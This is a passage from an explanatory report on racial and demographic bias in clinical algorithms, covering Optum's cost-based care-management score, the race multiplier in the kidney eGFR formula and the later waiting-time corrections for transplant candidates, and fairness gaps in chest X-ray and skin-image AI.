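The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance and health-care company UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019 New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive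 of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

This was true, but it did not answer the complaint that hospitals were using a prediction of cost to judge who needed care. The company made a better argument in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, saying that the score was "just one of many data elements" in choosing patients and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

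At the hospital in the study, doctors' knowledge made little difference to the racial mix of enrolled patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is well within chance. Enrolment depended on administrative rules as well as on doctors.

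In December 2019 Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to the federal Medicare agency, the Federal Trade Commission and five large health insurers, including UnitedHealth, to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms (Park 2019, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*). In 2020 Congress asked the federal agency for health-care research to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Impact Pro's score did not use race, so that request did not quite fit this case. No outcome of New York's enquiry seems to have become public.

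### Did the products change?

In 2019 the researchers hoped that the company would include the improvements in a future version. The Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the printed record of a February 2024 hearing, quotes Obermeyer as saying that it was "not totally clear what has happened" since the joint work. He did not know whether Optum was selling the new version or the old one.

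Obermeyer was more definite about the wider industry, stating in his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". At the hearing he explained that none of the companies had publicly disavowed cost-based scores. Their silence is a reason for suspicion, but a company could have replaced the label without announcing it. At least one competitor, Milliman (2020), announced that it was testing its own risk models for this bias on Medicare data.

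Some of the numbers quoted are much less certain than they seem. The 2019 paper cites an industry estimate that tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year. That figure covers the whole class of products, many of them made by other organisations, and counts everyone scored, not everyone harmed. At the hearing Wyden suggested that 100 million patients were still suffering discrimination, and soon afterwards attributed this number to Obermeyer, who had said only that he believed the scores were still in use.

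He asked Congress for two rules: a developer should state exactly what its score predicts, and someone independent should test the score on new data. The first would be cheap and would probably have prevented much of the trouble here. A hospital that buys a "cost score" has an obvious reason to ask whether cost is what it wants to know. (Obermeyer disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers independent tests, free of charge.)

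### Objections to the study

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, objected that the study covered only one academic medical centre. She said good practice is to combine such a score with other information, and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The company's replication found the same gap in illness across the country, which largely answers her first point. But the percentile thresholds, the doctors' decisions and the 46.5% figure all come from a single hospital, and other hospitals may have used the score more carefully. Burghard also noted that the product was a rules-based system and not AI, but rules designed to predict cost have the same flaw.

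The measure of illness, a count of chronic conditions, is also open to question because it gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It also depends on diagnosis, so it can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, acknowledges this and adds that blood pressure readings exist only for patients who show up. It therefore recommends checking several measures of health.

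Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national survey that gave everyone a blood test for diabetes. Scores trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's records missed illness in the same way, the true gap in illness was wider than 4.8 against 3.8, and the finding of bias would be stronger. But the repair would be less complete, because a model trained on diagnoses would still miss people whom doctors had not diagnosed.

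The *Playbook* describes one way around this. An organisation that wanted to help people with poorly controlled diabetes trained its model only on patients who had taken a blood-sugar test. It then applied the model to untested people and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. This avoids treating a missing test as a normal result, but the predictions may be less reliable for people who differ from those already tested.

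Neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. A moderately ill person who needs help managing medicines might benefit more than someone with six advanced diseases. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal score would estimate this benefit, and that health systems assume the neediest patients will gain the most. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

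Past enrolment can also distort the data. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) uses chronic conditions as the reference and measures how often high cost is wrong by that standard. The error rates differed substantially between enrolled and unenrolled patients. Developers who pool all patients to estimate these rates could therefore correct by the wrong amount.

### Replications and later audits

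Other data support the main finding. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found racial bias in data from a nationally representative survey and showed that models trained on the data to predict high spending reproduced the bias. Obermeyer's group reports in the *Playbook* that it replicated the result with other organisations.

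The group found the same kind of mistake in tools that do not predict cost. Most American emergency departments sort patients with an index that depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects each patient to use. At one large medical centre, the index identified critical conditions more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. Models that predict missed appointments have a similar flaw if clinics use them to pick out unreliable patients, because people also miss appointments when they have no transport.

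A hospital that has only billing data cannot change the label so easily. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that leaving information out can sometimes help. Suppose two patients had the same bills last year, but one lives next to a hospital. That patient is probably less ill, because easy access makes a minor problem more likely to lead to a bill. Easy access will probably also mean higher bills next year, so a cost model that includes distance to the hospital will raise this patient's score when it should lower it. In general, analysts should drop a variable if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with higher values of the label but lower values of the outcome they actually want to predict, or the reverse.

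The 2023 version of the paper tests this on data from the Obermeyer study. The researchers trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some variables improved both accuracy and equity. The *Playbook*'s advice to focus on the label and not the inputs is right when a better label is available, but otherwise the choice of inputs matters a good deal.

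Hospital scores do not all err in the same direction. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* examines scores that predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital. In most Maryland hospitals, two of the models had higher false positive rates for Black patients and higher false negative rates for white patients. If a flag brings extra support, white patients who needed it were more likely to miss out. However, these error rates are based on recorded readmissions, so they may reflect different base rates, and they do not count people who were ill but never came back.

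Recent work on the care-management score mostly tests new auditing methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. Hospitals could therefore run such a check before building a full model. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses the score to test a method for finding smaller groups of patients whose risk a model misjudges.

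Both studies rely on data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Because medical records are private, the public file contains synthetic records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. It also lacks the variables needed to retrain the original algorithm. Researchers can use it to study how cost and illness diverged at one hospital between 2013 and 2015, but not to find out whether the scores companies sell in 2026 still have the same fault.

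## The race term in the kidney-function formula

Unlike the care-management score, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race, the standard American formulas for kidney function included race. From 1999 to 2021, they raised the result for every patient recorded as Black. A higher result means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant waiting list. American transplant hospitals later had to search old records and credit affected patients with the waiting time they had lost. None of the earlier cases led to this kind of remedy.

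### From a blood test to the transplant list

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors can measure it by injecting a tracer and timing how fast it disappears, but this takes too long for routine use. Laboratories instead estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove and that builds up as they fail. The estimate, called the eGFR, is given in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size.

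An eGFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, and doctors usually refer patients to a specialist when it falls below 30. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or less, or once they start dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. The wait averages three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

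### The multiplier of 1.159

A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the most widely used version in 2009. It appears in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney institute. For a patient with raised creatinine, it comes to

$$\text{eGFR}=141\times\left(\frac{c}{\kappa}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.018\ [\text{if female}]\times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}],$$

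where $c$ is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. An earlier formula, from 1999, had used a multiplier of 1.21.

Researchers derived the 1.159 multiplier from data on 8,254 people with measured GFR. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher than others. Investigators suggested that Black people had more muscle and so produced more creatinine, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts, but nobody established that muscle caused the difference. An average difference is also a crude guide to individuals, because "Black" is a social category that covers people of very different ancestry and build. For a patient with one Black and one white parent, the formula gave two possible results, and doctors had no medical rule for choosing between them.

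Without the multiplier, a 54-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.61 has an eGFR of 18 and can start collecting waiting time. If his record lists him as Black, the multiplier raises his eGFR to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), and he can't. In effect, the multiplier lowered the threshold for Black patients from 20 to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159).

### Evidence of delay

One study estimated, from how fast patients' kidney function declined, that Black patients took a median of half a year longer to reach an estimated kidney function of 20 with the multiplier than without it, according to DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*. Another study found that Black patients whom the calculation treated as non-Black joined the waiting list earlier than those it treated as Black, but their kidneys failed no sooner (Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation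 wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021)). This suggests that they were listed earlier because of the classification rather than because their disease progressed faster.

Such a delay could be defended if Black patients' kidneys worked better than creatinine implies. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* tested this in Black patients with measured GFRs between 15 and 45. The multiplier made the average estimate less accurate. Measured GFR averaged 31.8, while the formula gave 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it. For patients with a measured GFR between 20 and 35, the estimate without the multiplier did not differ significantly from the measurement. These results apply to people approaching the transplant list and don't show how the multiplier affected estimates for healthier people.

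### The equation without race

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended a race-free equation in 2021. Nephrologist Vanessa Grubbs recalls "a really heated battle" in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). Some opponents argued that the change would not resolve disparities in kidney disease.

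The simplest option was to delete the multiplier. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that this would raise the share of Black adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. The CKD-EPI researchers instead refitted the whole formula without race, unlike the Dutch probation service, which had dropped migration background from OxRec without refitting. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021) compares the options with measured GFR in people at all levels of kidney function. The last two columns apply each formula to the 54-year-old man.

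| Formula | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients | The man's eGFR if Black | The man's eGFR if not Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 19.2 | 19.2 |

If two groups differ in average GFR at the same creatinine, age and sex, no formula that uses only those three facts can be right on average for both. The 2021 equation splits the error between them. For 54-year-old men, transplant waiting time used to start at a creatinine of about 3.7 mg/dL for Black patients and 3.3 for everyone else. It now starts at about 3.5 for all.

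The change hardly makes the formula more accurate. The typical error has grown for other patients and is almost the same size for Black patients, whose estimates now tend to be too low instead of too high. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney failure, while one that is too low leads to earlier tests and an earlier place on the transplant list, though it can also label healthy people as ill.

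Individual estimates also remain less reliable for Black patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a pooled analysis of several studies, reports that 82.6% of estimates from formulas based on creatinine alone fell within 30% of the measured value for Black participants, compared with 87.2% for others.

### Patients who are not Black

Some laboratories have not adopted the 2021 equation, mainly because it lowers accuracy for other patients. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 formula without the multiplier because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. But for Black Europeans, this formula is the least accurate of the three options in the table.

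A white patient whose eGFR rises from 18.0 to 19.2 under the new equation still qualifies for the transplant list, but one whose eGFR was 19.5 under the old equation may now be above the threshold and have to wait until the disease progresses. Few people are that close to a threshold. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a Dutch study, found that the new equation lowered the recorded rate of kidney disease among people of non-African descent and raised it among those of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin. Both equations classified roughly 99% of participants the same way.

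### Drug doses

Kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or choose another drug when eGFR is low. Critics worried that lower estimates would keep Black patients from getting effective treatment. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, is ruled out below an eGFR of 30. A 54-year-old Black man whose estimate was 32 under the old formula gets about 29 under the new one. Other patients face the opposite risk, because an estimate that is too high can lead to an overdose.

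One reply is that many drug doses never depended on the race term. Pharmacists have long used the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976, which includes weight, age, sex and creatinine but not race. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for replacing it with race-free eGFR, adjusted for each patient's body surface area. That adjustment can matter more than the race term did. For a large patient with a surface area of 2.1 square metres and an eGFR of 50, the adjustment gives about 61 millilitres a minute (50 × 2.1/1.73), or 21% more. It doesn't remove the error in the original estimate, so patients taking a drug with a narrow safety margin may still need a better test.

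### Kidney donation

A living donor needs healthy kidneys, so a lower estimate of kidney function could exclude some Black volunteers. Because many donors give to relatives, Black patients would then lose potential kidneys. But an estimate that is too high could lead a hospital to accept a donor who cannot safely give up a kidney.

The usual answer is that hospitals should not use an estimate to decide who can donate. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* states that eGFR cannot replace direct measurement for assessing donors. This answer is convincing when volunteers reach that measurement, but less so if a hospital turns them away after the first blood test.

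Race was also a factor in a separate score that predicts how long a kidney from a deceased donor will last. The score rated kidneys from Black donors as less suitable until the transplant network approved removing race from it, according to the American Kidney Fund.

### The case for cystatin C

Cystatin C is a protein that most cells produce, and its level in the blood depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared the two markers in 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, using self-reported race, genetic ancestry and the creatinine in their urine. They concluded that leaving race out of a creatinine formula systematically misclassified patients, even after allowing for many other influences on creatinine. Estimates based on cystatin C were similarly accurate without a race term.

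The 2021 equation has a companion formula that combines creatinine and cystatin C. It was more accurate than formulas using either marker alone and had smaller differences between Black and other participants. In the pooled analysis, combined formulas came within 30% of the measured value for 88.1% of Black participants. These results strongly support testing cystatin C when a result is close to a threshold, although the test costs more and steroids or thyroid disease can distort its results.

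A more accurate formula may also do less to equalize access to transplants. Ku, a researcher quoted in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds*, found that the combined formula still left racial differences in the waiting time patients build up before dialysis, while the race-free creatinine formula did not. This is probably because the creatinine formula underestimates Black patients' kidney function and so qualifies them earlier, which offsets their later referral and faster decline. People who want eGFR to be as accurate as possible will see this underestimate as an error, but it may appeal to those who want equal access to transplants.

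### Giving waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban did not restore time that people already on the list had lost. That December the board voted unanimously to correct their waiting times from 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

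Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), candidates registered as Black can have the start of their waiting time moved back to the date of an old eGFR test if the result was above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the race term. Every kidney transplant programme had a year to notify all its candidates, check its whole list and apply to OPTN on behalf of everyone eligible, submitting both figures with a doctor's signature. Good Morning America describes a patient whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

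The correction can exceed the delay that the multiplier caused. Candidates who are not on dialysis normally collect time only from the day they register, even if years have passed since their eGFR fell to 20. A corrected date can precede registration, so it also makes up for late referral or slow paperwork. This probably helps explain why the median correction was 1.7 years, while the multiplier caused an estimated delay of half a year. The generous rule is defensible, because a lower result might have prompted an earlier referral and nobody can now establish when each person would have registered.

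The new formula does not use race, but the remedy still has to, because the old formula's multiplier was applied only to patients recorded as Black. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) records that some respondents to a consultation on later changes to the rule warned that programmes might overlook candidates of mixed ethnicity.

### The transplants that followed

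By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections totalling 51,061 years. The middle half gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the largest correction was 21.2 years. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports these figures from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Estimates of the share of Black candidates who benefited differ, probably because they cover different groups. Oza gives 27%, another study found 32% of listings in the first year, and dividing 21,119 by the 56,344 Black candidates in Khazanchi's analysis gives 37%.

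Of those with corrections, 7,484 received a kidney during the study period, though some would have received one anyway. To estimate the policy's effect, the researchers compared trends in transplant rates before and after January 2023. That month, the rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then fell at the same pace, by 0.10 per 1,000 a month for Black candidates, so the later decline does not show that Black candidates lost their gain relative to others.

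A monitoring report for OPTN, by Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compares the periods before and after the ban of July 2022:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients' share of all kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who had not yet started dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
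| Deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, white | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, Black | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, white | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The chance of a transplant within a year rose as much for Asian candidates, who got no correction, as for Black candidates, and deaths fell in both groups shown. These simple comparisons are therefore weak evidence about the policy. Khazanchi's study is better evidence because it tests for a sudden change when the corrections began.

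An editorial published with that study went too far in arguing that the results refuted "zero-sum concerns" about other patients. Transplants rose by 11% between Li's two periods, and Khazanchi told Oza that a larger supply of kidneys might explain why other candidates' rates held up. White patients received more kidneys (21,843, up from 20,998), but their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. When kidneys are scarce, moving some people up the list must move others down, even if a growing supply hides the effect. The case for the corrections is that the people who moved up had been too low on the list.

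### People without old blood tests

The correction depends on patients' laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, while 104 had no suitable laboratory results. The others had already had a transplant, left the waiting list or died.

People who rarely saw a doctor are the least likely to have an old test, and some learn of their disease only when their kidneys fail. The cost-based care-management score also worked against patients with poor access to care. A correction to the list also can't help people who never joined it. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund argues in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the policy made up for a historical wrong, but getting onto the list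 remains the main obstacle.

Hospitals also differ in how thoroughly they search. Since 10 September 2025, OPTN has required each programme to have a written procedure that names the records it will check, and to tell every candidate whether they qualify. Programmes had until 11 September 2026 to notify everyone registered since January 2024. Poff reports that transplant hospitals objected to the extra work, but that OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee decided patients' need to know outweighed it.

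### Other formulas that adjust for race

By November 2026 a growing number of medical specialties had moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But Oza had reported in March 2026 that dozens of tools still used race. Khazanchi wants a similar remedy for race-adjusted lung tests, which affect workers' compensation. The adjustment lowers the lung capacity considered normal for Black people, so the same damage can look less serious in a Black worker. Recalculating old claims would cost insurers or employers money, but it would not move another patient down a waiting list.

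## AI that reads chest X-rays and skin images

Programs that diagnose disease from images have no explicit race term like the one in the old kidney formula, and most receive only the image. Some still miss disease more often in some groups than in others, and researchers disagree about why.

### From a radiologist's report to "no finding"

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable weights that turns the brightness of each pixel into a score for each condition. Developers train it on many labelled X-rays. They usually get the labels by running software over the radiologists' original reports rather than writing them by hand. For each of about 14 conditions, the software records whether the report confirms it, rules it out, leaves it uncertain or doesn't mention it.

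In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues counted a condition as present only if the X-ray's report confirmed it. They labelled an X-ray "no finding" if the report confirmed none, so an X-ray whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia counted as healthy.

The trained network estimates how likely it is that a new X-ray deserves the "no finding" label, and a threshold turns this estimate into a yes or no. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise

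$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of healthy patients called healthy, $FP$ the number of ill patients called healthy, and $FN$ the number of healthy patients called ill. The formula gives both errors equal weight, although a missed disease usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

Programs that read skin images learn from photographs in the same way. Their labels come from dermatologists who looked at the picture or, more reliably, from biopsies.

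### Missed disease in under-served groups

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of network on three public collections, and on all 707,626 images together:

| Collection | Source | Images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | A Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 0.834 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 0.805 |
| ChestX-ray14 | A US government research hospital, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 0.835 |

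They then measured how often the network labelled ill patients healthy, which is the false negative rate for disease. Researchers often call it the false positive rate for "no finding". Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In that data, the network missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the network missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

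Women and younger patients also fared worst in the Stanford data. In the third collection, men and people over 80 fared worst, perhaps because few patients were that old and the hospital admits only people whose illness it is studying.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Random mistakes would have raised both rates, so the network was biased towards labelling these patients healthy. But when it reported "no finding", it was right more often for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, because a smaller share of women and younger patients were ill. As with COMPAS, which group fares better depends on the measure.

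### Labels, prevalence and the shared threshold

In a published reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that these gaps do not prove the network was biased. The gaps could also arise because disease is more common in some groups. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. A network that has learned this difference will rate the younger Black women as more likely to be healthy, and using a single threshold for both groups will then produce unequal errors.

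Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that a group is still disadvantaged if a program misses illness in its members more often, even if this happens because fewer of them are ill.

The other explanation is that the labels are wrong. If doctors missed disease more often in some groups, a network that repeats their mistakes will look accurate, just as essay software does when it copies biased human marks. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test data, so both contain the same kinds of mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a test cannot distinguish a biased network from biased data.

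This objection is serious, but it does not fully explain the results. If the labels missed diagnoses in the neglected groups, an accurate network would seem to raise too many false alarms in those groups, but the study found fewer. The observed pattern could come from a network that had learned from such labels to predict less disease in those groups, or from a real difference in prevalence.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) tested the labels by comparing eight radiologists' readings of 500 patients. The radiologists disagreed about equally often in every group, and the study concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause. However, this comparison would not reveal a mistake that all eight tend to make.

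More recent work looks at the threshold. Suppose a program scores ill patients in group A evenly between 40 and 100 and healthy ones evenly between 10 and 70, and every score in group B is ten points lower. It ranks patients equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.875, but a shared threshold gives unequal errors:

| Threshold for reporting disease | Missed disease, A | Missed disease, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B |
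|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 for everyone | 25% | 42% | 25% | 8% |
| 55 for A, 45 for B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The scores are invented, but *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. No model's AUC differed significantly between races within either the Boston or the Stanford hospital. At the shared threshold, however, false-alarm rates differed significantly between races for 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. The result held whether the researchers first trained the image-processing part of the model on racially balanced data or left it untrained. This suggests that the gap comes from the patients and labels used for the final classifier.

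Models sometimes rank patients less accurately for one sex than for the other. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women in the Stanford data, and moving a threshold would not close that gap. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant difference in ranking accuracy between the sexes in only one dataset.

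If the threshold causes the gap, a hospital could set a different one for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the number of thresholds multiplies with every added trait, that small groups give unreliable estimates, and that race has no clear boundaries. The hospital would also have to read the same X-ray differently depending on the patient's recorded race, much as the kidney formula did with a blood test. Lotfinia and colleagues describe a study by Lotter that instead set separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back, which reduced the racial gap in missed disease without using race.

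### Models that recognise race

Leaving race out of the data does not hide it from an image model. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that this was impossible. The researchers then tried to predict race from other facts that might explain the result:

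| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of the other factors the researchers tested predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks still identified race better than chance when the researchers shrank an X-ray to 4 by 4 pixels, and one-ninth of the picture usually worked almost as well as the whole. Nobody could identify a feature that revealed race, so developers do not know what to remove.

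The result does not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks given heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and that they seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A network that can recognise race may use it as a shortcut when diagnosing disease, though it does not necessarily do so. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Medical equipment can also be a shortcut, such as the chest drain that doctors often use to treat a collapsed lung, which is visible on an X-ray. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how well the internal signals of MedGemma, a medical AI model, distinguish collapsed lungs from other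 X-rays. The AUC was 0.82, but it fell to 0.63 when the test included only collapsed lungs without a visible drain, so the model did worse on patients who had not yet been treated.

### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found signs that models use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. Models whose internal features contained more information about a patient's age, race or sex tended to show larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. This is only a correlation, but it suggested a remedy.

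Researchers tested several corrections. One gives more weight to under-represented groups during training. Another trains the network against a second model that predicts the patient's group from the network's internal features, until the second model can no longer do so. These methods worked in Boston, where ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

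The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that ranked patients well in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness often did not carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of condition and patient trait they examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

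The invented thresholds above show how this can happen. If group B's scores at a second hospital are no lower than group A's, the corrected threshold of 45 will reverse the gap it was meant to close, with 8% of ill patients missed in group B and 25% in group A. It will also raise false alarms for 42% of healthy patients in group B.

A model that needs no correction for fairness where it was trained can become unfair when used elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained a model at Stanford that missed disease equally often in men and women there. In Boston, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

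Choosing the model with the smallest gap between patient groups on its original data was therefore not the best way to get a fair model elsewhere. Models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' traits were fairer elsewhere, on average, across 42 tests. But making errors more equal often made calibration less equal, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem would predict. Yang and colleagues also noted that the American regulator did not require developers to test such models at an outside hospital, a test that would have exposed these failures.

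### Dark skin and unfamiliar diseases

Before 2022, no public collection for testing skin AI included biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford. They classified patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is an imperfect measure of colour. They matched the lightest and darkest groups by diagnosis, age, sex and photograph date.

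Three well-known programs had reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their own data. On the new photographs they did much worse, especially for dark skin. The researchers then used these photographs to fine-tune the two programs whose weights they had:

| Program | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
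| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

At its usual threshold, ModelDerm detected about 20 of 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of 48 on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 34 of the cancers on light skin and 11 of those on dark skin. HAM 10000 classified most lesions as benign regardless of skin tone.

Dermatologists who saw only the photographs also did worse on dark skin, catching 59% of cancers compared with 72% on light skin. Labels based on their judgement are therefore less reliable for dark skin. Fine-tuning the models on a few hundred well-labelled images closed their gap between light and dark skin, but all the images came from one institution, so the fix may not work elsewhere.

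When these programs fail in ordinary clinics, the diseases they were trained on may matter more than patients' skin tone. Most of them learned from pictures of possible cancers, while many patients have eczema or an infection. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. When a cancer-trained model had to sort unfamiliar conditions into broad categories, its average accuracy across the categories fell from 62% to 21%. The gap between skin tones in four models was 10 to 18 points, and the models sometimes did worst on the lightest skin.

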